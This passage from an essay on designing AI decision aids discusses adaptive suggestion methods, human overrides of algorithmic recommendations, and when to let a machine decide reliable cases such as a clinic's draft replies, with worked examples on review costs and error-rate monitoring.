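Designing advice in this way requires estimating what the user will accept and what she will do otherwise. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, propose a method for estimating both while making suggestions. The machine starts with a range of guesses about the user. After each suggestion, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted her action. It then makes the suggestion that should work best for the kind of user she appears to be.

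Their example shows why both estimates matter. A user working alone takes a safe path worth 0.5 points. On a riskier path, she gains 1 point if she makes the right choice at the end and loses 1 point if she makes the wrong one, and without advice she would choose at random. Recommending the risky path lowers her average to about 0.44 if she accepts a quarter of the suggestions, and raises it only if she accepts more than half.

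In computer simulations of a user navigating a grid, the method clearly outperformed recommending the ideal route when the user accepted at most 30% of suggestions. It did about as well as a program that started with information about how she behaved. The researchers also simulated a user who accepted fewer suggestions over time, and gave the program the option of making no suggestion. The program then reserved its suggestions for the most important moments, much as a machine that withholds advice would. The greatest danger was overestimating how much she would accept. Dieckow and Murena have not yet tested the method on people, so its effects on effort and tolerance are unknown.

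Both approaches are also limited because they describe how often a person departs from advice, but not whether she has a good reason. A manager who refuses to cut the price because a competitor has just closed would look the same as one who refuses out of habit. If the program responded by suggesting her usual order and price, she would not see its estimate that 200 coats would sell at £80. She could no longer use the suggestion as evidence about demand, because the program would have chosen it partly to fit her expected behaviour. Showing the estimate separately from the advice would avoid this problem, but would give her more to read.

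### Taking the person out of the reliable cases

All these designs leave the decision with a person. The alternative is to let the machine decide the cases where it is reliable. In the fact-checking experiment, this produced more correct answers than showing people the machine's probability every time. People spend no effort on the cases the machine decides, and a tired reviewer who has stopped reading can't cause errors in them.

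Field evidence also shows that overriding a tool can reduce profits overall, even though people can recognise some cases where the tool is wrong. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe an experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car parts retailer, where merchants overrode 71% of a tool's recommendations and reduced profitability by 5.8%. But the overrides increased profitability for products early in their life, when the tool had little sales history to use. Alibaba's packing software didn't account for which items could be folded or squashed, so packers fitted some orders into smaller boxes than it suggested.

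Suppose a clinic's software assigns high confidence to 800 of its 1,000 draft replies, and 1% of those 800 contain a serious error. A doctor who reviews them catches four of the eight errors but makes 16 of the sound drafts worse. Her review does more good than harm only if the errors she catches are, on average, more than four times as harmful as the changes that make drafts worse. That may be true if the errors are missed emergencies and her changes only make some replies less clear.

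If she spends 30 seconds on each of the 800 drafts, leaving them to the machine would give her two more minutes for each of the other 200. She would be more likely to finish checking those, but she would spend her whole day on difficult messages. She might get worse at recognising a good reply if she rarely saw an easy case, and some doctors would object to patients receiving answers that nobody had read.

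The arrangement also depends on the machine staying reliable. At an error rate of 1%, a random sample of 40 of the 800 automatic replies would contain at least one error about a third of the time. At 2%, it would contain at least one just over half the time, so the clinic could need many rounds of checking to notice that the rate had doubled.
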